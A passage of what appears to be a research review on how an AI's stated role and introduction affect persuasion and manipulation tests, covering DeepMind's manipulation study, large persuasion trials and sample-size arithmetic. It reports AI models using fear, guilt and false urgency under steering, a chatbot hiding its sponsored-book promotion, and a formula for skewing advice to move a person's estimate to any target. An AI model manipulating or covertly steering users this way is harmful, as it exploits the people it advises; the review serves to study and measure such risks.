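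Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models can be biased, without being told in which direction, and that AI companies try to correct this. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources that favoured the party the participants opposed. One of these groups also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

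Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the warning that included the photograph, it fell by 0.86 points, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The version without the photograph reduced persuasion by 23%. Both party warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the notice about bias in general.

If the investment experiment's groups were comparable, a cut of 28% would be well outside the range its results allow for the bank's notice. The contrast fits the idea that people need to know which way a source leans. But telling people that a source favours the opposing party may also provoke political loyalty, which telling them about a bank's bonus would not. A cleaner test would tell some investors that the bank earns its bonus only if they choose provider B, and tell others only that it earns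 a bonus.

Even with the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its persuasive effect. People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT, so they were not simply ignoring the warning. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations. Their extra resistance was also a drawback, because ChatGPT was giving them the expert consensus. A warning that protects people from misleading advice can also make them discount accurate advice.

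### When the adviser anticipates the discount

The City Manager Game, the forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, used labels that suggest whose interests a source serves without stating them. A player might expect "enterprise AI", the city's own system, to serve the city and "personal AI" to serve the player.

The results are too imprecise to show whether this mattered. The 95% interval for the enterprise AI's pooled weight of 0.65 runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and those for the other two sources run from about 0.36 to 0.71. The averages of individual scores are more precise. The enterprise AI's average was 0.06 below the human expert's, and the p-value of 0.178 implies a margin of error of about 0.08. The human's true advantage could therefore be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.14, which is close to the gaps Logg and colleagues found between "algorithm" and "people". Any gap could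 also come from the different forecasting problems.

When players saw figures from both AIs, their final forecasts gave, on average, 35% of the weight to their own first estimate, 37% to the enterprise AI and 28% to the personal AI. With those weights, a town finance officer who first estimated $40,000, then saw $60,000 from the town's enterprise AI and $50,000 from a personal AI, would settle on about $50,200.

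An adviser that can predict how people will treat its advice can adjust for it. Liu and Sinchaisri work out mathematically what an adviser should recommend to bring someone's final answer to a chosen target. With only one adviser, their formula is equivalent to:

recommendation = first estimate + (target − first estimate) / weight of advice

If the officer gives the advice a weight of 0.65, the adviser should recommend about $70,800 to move the officer from $40,000 to $60,000. If a disclosure lowered the weight to 0.5, recommending $80,000 would have the same effect. The formula assumes that the officer gives an extreme figure as much weight as a moderate one, but a recommendation of $80,000 might make the officer suspicious.

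The researchers tried a simpler version of this strategy in some rounds of the game. They made the enterprise AI's forecast wrong by the same amount as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. For example, if the right answer was 400 grant applications and the personal AI predicted 460, the enterprise AI would predict 340. Players did not know about the adjustment. Their final forecasts were off by 24.9 on average, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI gave its ordinary advice. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher, so the strategy may not have helped.

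The aim here was to make players more accurate, but an institution could set the mathematical model's target to whatever it wants. Players saw the same "enterprise AI" label whether the forecast was ordinary or deliberately skewed.

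## What do current tests of AI persuasion and manipulation tell participants about the AI?

Participants in these tests learn very different things about the AI. Some researchers tell them beforehand that it will try to change their minds, some do not reveal whether the other party is an AI, and some present the AI as a new investment or health product. In a large study of manipulation, Google DeepMind introduced its AI differently for different topics, so the results cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the introduction. The raw counts also suggest that the AI's apparent success in one topic depends heavily on what the control group read.

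### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exaggerating a danger. It measures propensity (how often the AI uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how often people change their beliefs or actions). Efficacy includes changes that followed from sound arguments, so it measures persuasion in general.

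Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of flip cards, and the rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind's language model. The model had a hidden goal of winning the person over to one side. The researchers gave it one of two kinds of instruction:

- With explicit steering, they told it to use particular manipulative tactics.
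- With non-explicit steering, they did not ask for any tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The flip cards also favoured one side, so the study compares a persuasive chatbot with persuasive cards. It does not show what would have happened if people had read neutral information or nothing.

The task depended on the subject. In the policy experiments, people rated a national policy, such as requiring some people to work to keep Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a sum in local currency) between a stable fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small real bonus. In health, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one stronger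 and the other safer. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the AI's way moved at least halfway from their first score to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. A belief counted as "flipped" if someone who leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

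### How much did the chatbot add to the cards?

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 316 people and failed to strengthen those of 328, while the cards strengthened the beliefs of 99 and failed with 489:

odds ratio = (316 / 328) / (99 / 489) = 4.76

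A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot and the cards did equally well.

| Outcome | Instruction to the AI | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Explicit | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
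| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

The chatbot changed beliefs about policy and finance more than the cards did, whichever instruction it had. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and were reliable only for petitions in the policy experiments and money in finance. In health, it did no better than the cards on most measures, and with non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

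Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But an odds ratio can be high either because the chatbot did well or because the cards did badly, and readers can use the published counts to check which happened.

| Share of people whose belief changed | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened after explicit steering | 56% | 49% | 59% |
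| Strengthened after flip cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Flipped after explicit steering | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Flipped after flip cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |

The chatbot strengthened beliefs least often in finance. The ratio of 4.76 is high because the finance cards rarely strengthened beliefs. If they had done so as often as the health cards, the ratio would have been 0.71. The flipped beliefs are better evidence that the chatbot did well in finance, since it flipped more beliefs there than in the other subjects. The ratio for flipped beliefs would fall from 3.44 to 2.16 if the health cards were used as the comparison.

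The scales may also have contributed. A person can be certain that the stable fund is better and still keep some money in the other one, because spreading investments is sensible. A person who is equally certain about a supplement has no similar reason to rate it below 100.

In finance, 62% of people invested their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. But they invested in whatever split they had chosen, even if the AI had argued against it. The conversation may have made people more confident in their own strategy without making them follow the AI's.

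Results also varied by country, and those from India differed reliably from those from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The materials could explain some of this, because Indian participants considered different policies and funds, such as a plan to replace farm subsidies with cash. But the health experiments used the same supplements in every country, and Indian participants still differed from both other groups on every measure.

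### Manipulative tactics did not reliably change more minds

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a second language model check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had tested how well the second model recognised the tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering, where nobody had asked Gemini to use them.

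Manipulative replies were more than three times as common with explicit steering as without it, but people's responses were almost the same. Beliefs strengthened in 56% of cases with explicit steering and 55% without it, and about 15% of people donated in each group. The 1-point difference in strengthened beliefs has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the extra manipulative replies could have had a small effect, but clearly not one in proportion to their number.

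In the other subjects, explicit steering sometimes worked better than non-explicit steering. It flipped 55% of opposing beliefs in health, compared with 41%, and strengthened more beliefs in both health and finance. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether manipulation caused the difference. The finding that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy therefore depends mainly on the policy experiments.

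People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the AI may have turned to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

The counts also depend on how the second model judged borderline cases. It classified 94.8% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human raters on only 57.3% of a deliberately difficult set. This makes the exact rates less certain, but it casts little doubt on which instruction produced more manipulation, because the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is so wide.

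When another language model played the participant instead of a person, the share of manipulative replies rose to 64.5% with explicit steering and 22.3% with non-explicit steering. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants converse differently from real ones. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have overestimated how often the model manipulated people in this experiment.

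### What did participants think they were using?

The way the researchers presented the study changed along with the subject, and so did the supposed source of the flip cards.

| Subject | What participants learned about the study | Supposed source of the flip cards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Local civic non-profits were partners in the experiment | Top Google Search results |
| Finance | They were testing an early version of an AI-driven investment platform | Financial analysts |
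| Health | They were testing an early version of an AI-powered health platform | Members of a focus group |

The AI had the same authority in every experiment, because the participant always made the final decision. It broadly acted as an adviser, although discussing a public policy differs from helping someone choose a product. Its label varied most, because finance and health participants had a reason to see the AI as part of a specialised service, while the policy experiments did not present it as a product.

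The appendices show little of what participants were told about the AI. The instructions for the finance bonus begin "To test the platform", and the questionnaire used in all three subjects refers to "the AI chatbot". The appendices print the cards, petitions and product descriptions in full, but not the opening instructions or the prompts that told Gemini what to do, so they do not show whether the AI had a name or a stated purpose in the policy experiments.

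Describing people as testers could have led them to assume that an investment platform was expert, to expect mistakes from an unfinished product, or to invest their bonus because trying the platform seemed to be part of the job. But people who read cards did the same investment task, so a general willingness to try the platform would have raised investment in both groups. The description would distort the comparison mainly if it made people respond differently to a chatbot than to cards.

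The description of the AI probably does not explain the whole gap between finance and health, because it was almost the same in both and the results were still very different. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found focus-group reviews more convincing than analysts' opinions. The cards also differed in style, as a health card might tell the story of somebody who fell asleep in 15 minutes, while a finance card made a general point about diversification. In the policy experiments, all six cards argued for one side, whereas in finance and health three praised one option and three criticised the other.

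The chatbot also seems to have performed worse in health. With non-explicit steering, participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. The researchers suspect that its built-in caution about health made it stick closely to the information they had supplied. The label may have lowered the ratings further, since people who expect a health platform could be especially disappointed by a repetitive AI. Testing this would require giving some health participants the same AI with a plainer description.

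### What participants learned in the large persuasion trials

Academic and government researchers have run several large trials of AI persuasion, most of which used a single description of the AI throughout. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. The consent form said the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. The researchers varied the model, its training, its persuasive strategy and whether it had information about the participant.

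Supplying plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when the AI was only told to be as persuasive as possible. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size differed by 3.5 points, which the researchers attribute to differences in OpenAI's later training. Accuracy fell as persuasion increased. When the newer version was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

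A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word persuasive message did, so even the format of an interaction with an AI can substantially change its influence.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election in the United States, Canada or Poland. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Even so, about six minutes of conversation moved support by nearly four points out of 100 in the American experiment, as PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports. The AI relied mainly on facts and evidence, some of it inaccurate.

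That shift is less than half the 9.4-point average in the British trials. Knowing about the attempt may have made participants wary, but opinions about presidential candidates are probably also harder to change than opinions about a less familiar policy. The studies also used different models. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that Lin and colleagues' participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment, which could make them respond differently from voters in a real campaign.

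Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for correct ones. The researchers told them that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". The partner was either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the researchers randomly chose whether the partner would argue for the right or wrong answer.

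Quiz takers gave an answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% of the time when a human did. These figures include people who would have given that answer anyway, so the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice is a better measure, as in Greubel and colleagues' investment experiment. Quiz takers were right 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for the right answer and 54.3% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a gap of 34 percentage points. With a human partner, the gap was 20 points.

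The gap was 53 points for the neutral AI adviser in the investment experiment. Comparing the two studies cannot show whether calling an AI an adviser gives it more influence than calling it a partner who may not be helpful, because the investment experiment also used a different model and a harder decision about fees.

### When nobody says whether it is an AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did not tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with AI models, human persuaders or, in a control group, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

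The AI moved political opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did and 4.6 points further than the debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, once the researchers allowed for chance.

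The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. People also rated this version 7.5 points more human-like on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeming more human did not make up for saying less, but the experiment changed both at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

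Participants who are told nothing about the persuader can probably still guess that it is a machine if it sends 300 well-organised words in under a second, as most people did with Jones and colleagues' AI "advisor". Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants to guess, because most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Their results show what happens when people form their own impression of the persuader, which may be close to the experience of somebody who receives an unexpected campaign message. The results are less informative about a finance officer who knows that the town's own AI system wrote a $60,000 proposal.

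The fourth experiment measured real donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

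The table sets these trials beside the DeepMind study.

| Test | What people learned about the AI | What the AI did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | The study might involve talking to an AI | Argued for a political position | Agreement from 0 to 100 |
| Lin and colleagues | It would try to persuade them | Argued for a candidate or, in one experiment, a ballot measure | Support for the candidate or measure |
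| Liu and colleagues | Their partner might be a human or an AI, and might not be helpful | Argued for a right or wrong quiz answer | Answers given |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Nothing about whether it was a human or an AI | Argued for a political position or encouraged a donation | Agreement and money donated |
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | Non-profits were partners in the experiment | Argued for or against a policy | Beliefs, petitions and donations |
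| Akbulut and colleagues, finance and health | They were testing an AI platform | Promoted a fund or a supplement | Beliefs, requests for an adviser and use of a bonus |

In every row, the AI talked to someone who then made up their own mind. None of these tests had the AI select what people saw, work with them as a teammate over time, or make a choice that took effect unless they stopped it. None randomly assigned the same AI to different roles. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to varying how the AI was presented in a political trial. They changed what people read about ChatGPT's bias but kept its task the same.

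### Averages that leave out the introduction

Reviews of persuasion studies cannot easily fill this gap, because they may not record how the original researchers introduced the AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between language models and humans, from seven studies with 17,422 people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which is indistinguishable from zero.

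That average is out of date. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and only five involved a conversation. Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment is among the seven studies, but Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with newer models came later. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, which also found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effects on attitudes or actual behaviour.

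The results in Hölbling and colleagues' review varied much more than chance would explain. The researchers tested whether the model, the subject and the format (conversation or single message) could account for the variation. None did so reliably on its own. Together they accounted for about 82% of it, but with only 12 results, a combination of features can fit well by luck.

The review also recorded features such as message length and personalisation, but not what participants knew about the source. Hölbling and colleagues selected studies strictly to keep "contextual framing" and software design from distorting the comparison. That makes sense if the aim is to measure the model alone. But studies that tell participants the source is an AI and studies that don't can both qualify, and the published list of features gives no way to compare them.

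### Safety tests and European rules

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind says the evaluations in its study are the basis for testing its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation. It has also added an exploratory "critical capability level" for manipulation to its safety framework. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. King notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world, and says DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents next.

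If a safety report gave only the ratio of 4.76 from finance, readers could take it as a property of Gemini 3 Pro. The same model scored 1.04 in health on the same measure, and both figures depend on the cards the researchers chose for comparison. To compare the result with another company's, a reader would need the underlying percentages, the control material and the introduction that participants read.

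The EU's AI Act and the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Article 5 of the Act bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". An AI that tried to frighten people and failed might therefore fall outside the ban.

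Researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to find out whether an AI is capable of it. Akbulut and colleagues instead looked for small changes in participants' behavior, such as giving up part of a bonus for an invented supplement, and treated them as a sign of what might happen when more is at stake. They also argue that developers should count a model's manipulative tactics before releasing it, because the tactics are wrong in themselves and developers can observe them at that stage.

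In the researchers' policy experiments, tactics and outcomes were not closely linked. The researchers suggest that counting tactics could help predict harm if they were, and it would be much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Without that link, a company that wants to know whether its model changes what people believe or do still has to test it on people, and has to decide how to introduce the AI to them.

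## Must a persuasion or manipulation test vary the AI's role to be valid?

Whether a test must vary the AI's role depends on what the researchers want to claim. A test with a single role can show that a model is able to change people's minds, but it is weaker evidence for ranking models, estimating a model's influence on its actual users, or concluding that this influence stays below a safety limit. Testing more roles can quickly become expensive, because finding out whether a model's influence depends on its role takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

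### Validity depends on the claim

In educational and psychological testing, validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI with the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that claim goes much further beyond what the test measured.

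Claims about persuasion can likewise go beyond what a test supports. Suppose an AI adviser raises people's support for spending $60,000 on playgrounds by 10 points out of 100. If researchers randomly assigned people to talk to the AI or not, the experiment has internal validity, meaning it shows that the conversation caused the change. Adding a condition that presents the AI as a teammate would not make that conclusion more certain.

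External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings and versions of the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration of factors such as the model version, the task and the participants' experience with AI. The AI's role is another such factor.

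Construct validity is whether a score measures what researchers say it measures. Suppose a model moves opinions by 10 points as an adviser, and researchers conclude that it is highly persuasive in general. If the score halves when the same model acts as a teammate, that conclusion is misleading. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* suggests stating any measurement as the amount of some concept in a population of instances. For persuasion, the instances are conversations, and nobody can tell which conversations a score covers without knowing the AI's role in them.

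### What each claim requires

| What the developer wants to claim | Roles the test needs |
|---|---|
| The model can persuade people | Any one role |
| One model is more persuasive than another | Enough roles to show that the order stays the same |
| The model has a certain amount of influence on its users | The roles in which people use it, weighted by how common they are |
| The model's influence stays below a safety limit | The most influential role that someone could plausibly give it |

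The invented figures below show how one of the claims can be true while another is false. They give the average change in opinion, in points out of 100, that two models cause in three roles.

| Role | Share of conversations | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 70% | 6 | 8 |
| Writing assistant | 25% | 4 | 5 |
| Companion | 5% | 12 | 7 |
| Weighted average | | 5.8 | 7.2 |

Any one row is enough to show that both models can persuade. But failure in one role doesn't show that a model can't persuade, because a model that persuaded no one as a writing assistant might still succeed as a companion.

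A role that raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change when a role raises one model's score more than another's, as the companion role does here. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), which is about carrying claims beyond a benchmark, names generalizability theory as the closest tradition in measurement. This branch of psychometrics splits the variation in scores into its sources, which here would be the model, the role and the particular combination of the two. Only variation from the combination can change a ranking, but a claim about the size of a model's influence also has to allow for variation between roles that affects all models alike.

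To estimate risk in use, a developer needs to know how people use the model. Testing model A only as an adviser would give 6, close to its weighted average of 5.8, so testing one role can be enough when it accounts for most use. Testing it only as a companion would give 12, about twice the average. A rare role may also deserve more weight than its frequency alone would give it if the people who use the AI that way are making expensive or irreversible decisions.

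A safety limit applies to the role in which a model has the most influence. If the limit were 10 points, model A would exceed it as a companion and model B would not exceed it in any role, even though model A has less influence on average. A person misusing a model chooses its role and will presumably choose one that works. The explicit steering that Akbulut and colleagues tested represents this kind of misuse.

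Testing several roles and reporting the highest result tends to overstate the model's influence. Suppose a developer tests five roles with 200 people each, and the model's true effect is to move opinions by 8 points in every role. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the highest of the five results will average about 10 points by chance. The developer needs to test the top role again on new people before concluding that the model has reached the limit.

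Tests also influence what developers work on. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of which models pose a systemic risk, and that optimising for a poor measure can turn into "teaching to the test". A manipulation test that always cast the AI as an adviser would give companies a reason to make their AI advisers safer, but little reason to examine their AI companions.

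### Two ways a role can change influence

A role can change what the model says, because developers write the role into its instructions. It can also change how people receive the same words, because they see the AI's role on the screen. In real products, changing the role usually has both effects.

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt that casts the model as a salesperson in a large electronics shop, talking to a customer who wants a microwave oven. The same prompt also specifies an outgoing personality and an emotional style. Someone who compared this salesperson with a reserved, matter-of-fact adviser could not tell whether the role or the manner had caused any difference in influence.

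*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect of instructions alone. In its experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time.

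| What the chatbot did | What participants learned | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | Nothing about sponsorship | 26.8% |
| Tried to persuade people to pick them | Nothing about sponsorship | 61.2% |
| Tried to persuade people while hiding the attempt | Nothing about sponsorship | 40.7% |
| Tried to persuade people | A warning, and a label on each sponsored book | 55.5% |

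The screen looked the same in the top two rows, but changing the AI's instructed role from curator to salesperson raised the share by 34 points. Telling the salesperson to be subtle then lowered the share by 20 points. By comparison, the warning and labels lowered it by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so their true effect could be anywhere from zero to a drop of about 12.

The results also make it harder to say which role is most influential. The open salesperson sold more sponsored books, but participants were worse at spotting which books the subtle one had promoted (9.5% accuracy, compared with 17.9%). Over many purchases, a salesperson whose promotion is harder to notice might have more influence than one who initially sells more. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models in any condition, so this experiment produced no ranking of models that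 a change of role could reverse.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how people respond to a chatbot's role separately from how the role changes the chatbot's behavior. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The researchers gave the chatbot the same instructions in all three groups and did not tell it which group a participant was in. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its persuasive goal.

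Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the label. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 2.1. When people could read the chatbot's instructions, opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

The label gave people little new information, since at least 98% of every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The instructions did give new information, because they presented the AI as a campaigner rather than a source of information. But they also revealed its method and its secrecy, so the change of role may account for only part of the drop. A null result for one description is therefore poor evidence about the effect of another that gives people new information.

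The description may also have altered the conversations, as with the mental health chatbot that some people believed cared about them. People who had read the instructions sent slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. Showing everyone messages the model wrote beforehand would prevent this, but the test would no longer involve a conversation.

### Crossing the two in one experiment

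Salvi and colleagues had no group in which a subtle salesperson recommended openly labelled books, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used only one set of instructions. Neither study can therefore show whether the effect of what people read about an AI depends on how the model has learned to behave in its role. A two-by-two experiment can test this by varying what people read and how the model has learned to behave separately.

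In the playground example, researchers would instruct the model to act as either an adviser or a teammate. Independently, they would introduce it to participants as either "your AI adviser" or "your AI teammate". They would randomly assign participants to the four resulting groups. The table uses invented numbers again to show how much each group's support for spending $60,000 might rise.

| | Introduced as an adviser | Introduced as a teammate | Effect of the introduction |
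|---|---|---|---|
| Model instructed to act as an adviser | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model instructed to act as a teammate | 6 | 11 | +5 |

The interaction effect is the difference between the two differences:

interaction = (11 − 6) − (10 − 10) = 5 points

In this example, the introduction matters for a model that writes like a teammate but not for one that writes like an adviser, perhaps because "let's get this sorted before Friday" sounds natural from a colleague and presumptuous from an adviser.

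Two simpler experiments would have missed this. If researchers had kept the adviser's instructions and changed only the introduction, they would have found no effect and might have concluded that introductions don't matter. If they had compared a complete adviser with a complete teammate, changing both the instructions and the introduction, they would have found 10 against 11 and might have concluded that roles don't matter.

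A fair comparison requires the same interface and the same rule for who makes the final decision in all four groups. The model must not mention its own role, or half the participants will notice a contradiction with what they were told. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards what role they thought the AI had. A group that talks to no AI is needed only to measure how persuasive the AI is overall, because that group's score cancels out when the interaction is calculated.

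The flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues already crossed two factors in this way, but both changed what the assistant wrote. Replacing one of them with a change in the introduction would give the design described here.

Authority is harder to include in a test, because an officer can leave a decision-maker's $60,000 budget in place without changing their own opinion. An experiment with a decision-maker would have to record which budgets took effect as well as what people thought of them.

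### How many people the experiment needs

Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why interactions are so expensive to detect. With N people split evenly between the four groups and a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are:

standard error of a main effect = 2σ / √N

standard error of an interaction = 4σ / √N

A main effect is the average effect of one factor, such as the introduction, across both sets of instructions. Estimating it means comparing one half of the participants with the other. An interaction estimate is less precise because it compares four quarters, each with a noisier average than a half, and the errors of all four add up.

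To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results imply a standard deviation of about 25 points. For a main effect of 5 points, that gives:

N = (2.8 × 2 × 25 / 5)² = 28² = 784

| Effect to detect | People in total | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 points | 784 | 196 |
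| Interaction of 5 points | 3,136 | 784 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 12,544 | 3,136 |

The last figure is more than the 10,101 people in all nine of Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments. In the medical research paper *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, halving the interaction to be detected from 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations also quadruples the required sample, from 2,656 to 10,624.

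Adding a third factor with two options, such as a second model, increases the required sample further. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, quotes a statistician's warning that the variance of a three-way interaction is 16 times that of a main effect. Testing whether the 5-point interaction between instructions and introduction differs by 5 points between two models would therefore take 12,544 people.

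The expected size of an interaction depends on its shape. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* distinguishes cases where one factor reverses the other's effect, removes it or only weakens it. Weakening is the hardest to detect. According to a calculation on the statistics blog Data Colada, if 100 people were enough to establish an effect, it takes 800 to show that something reduces it by 70%. Gelman's factor of 16 comes from assuming that an interaction is half the size of the main effect, which he considers a reasonable default but not a law.

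A study that is too small can also mislead. With 784 people, researchers would have about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction of 2.5 points. By Gelman's calculation, statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true effect, or between 8 and 9 points here. A developer might then redesign a product around a role effect that is much smaller than the study reported.

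Researchers sometimes avoid the expense by testing each role's effect separately, which Data Colada identifies as a common mistake. Suppose an AI moves opinions by 6 points as an adviser and 4 as a teammate, each with a margin of error of 5. The adviser's effect is statistically significant and the teammate's isn't, but the difference between them is only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the role matters.

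These sample sizes depend on the unexplained variation and the significance threshold. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's published margins of error imply that their statistical model reduced the unexplained variation to roughly 20 points, in which case the 5-point interaction would need about 2,000 people. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI, although it allows exceptions for replications and very large registered studies. Under that threshold, and with the original 25 points of variation, the same interaction would need about 5,300 people.

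### Reasons not to vary the role every time

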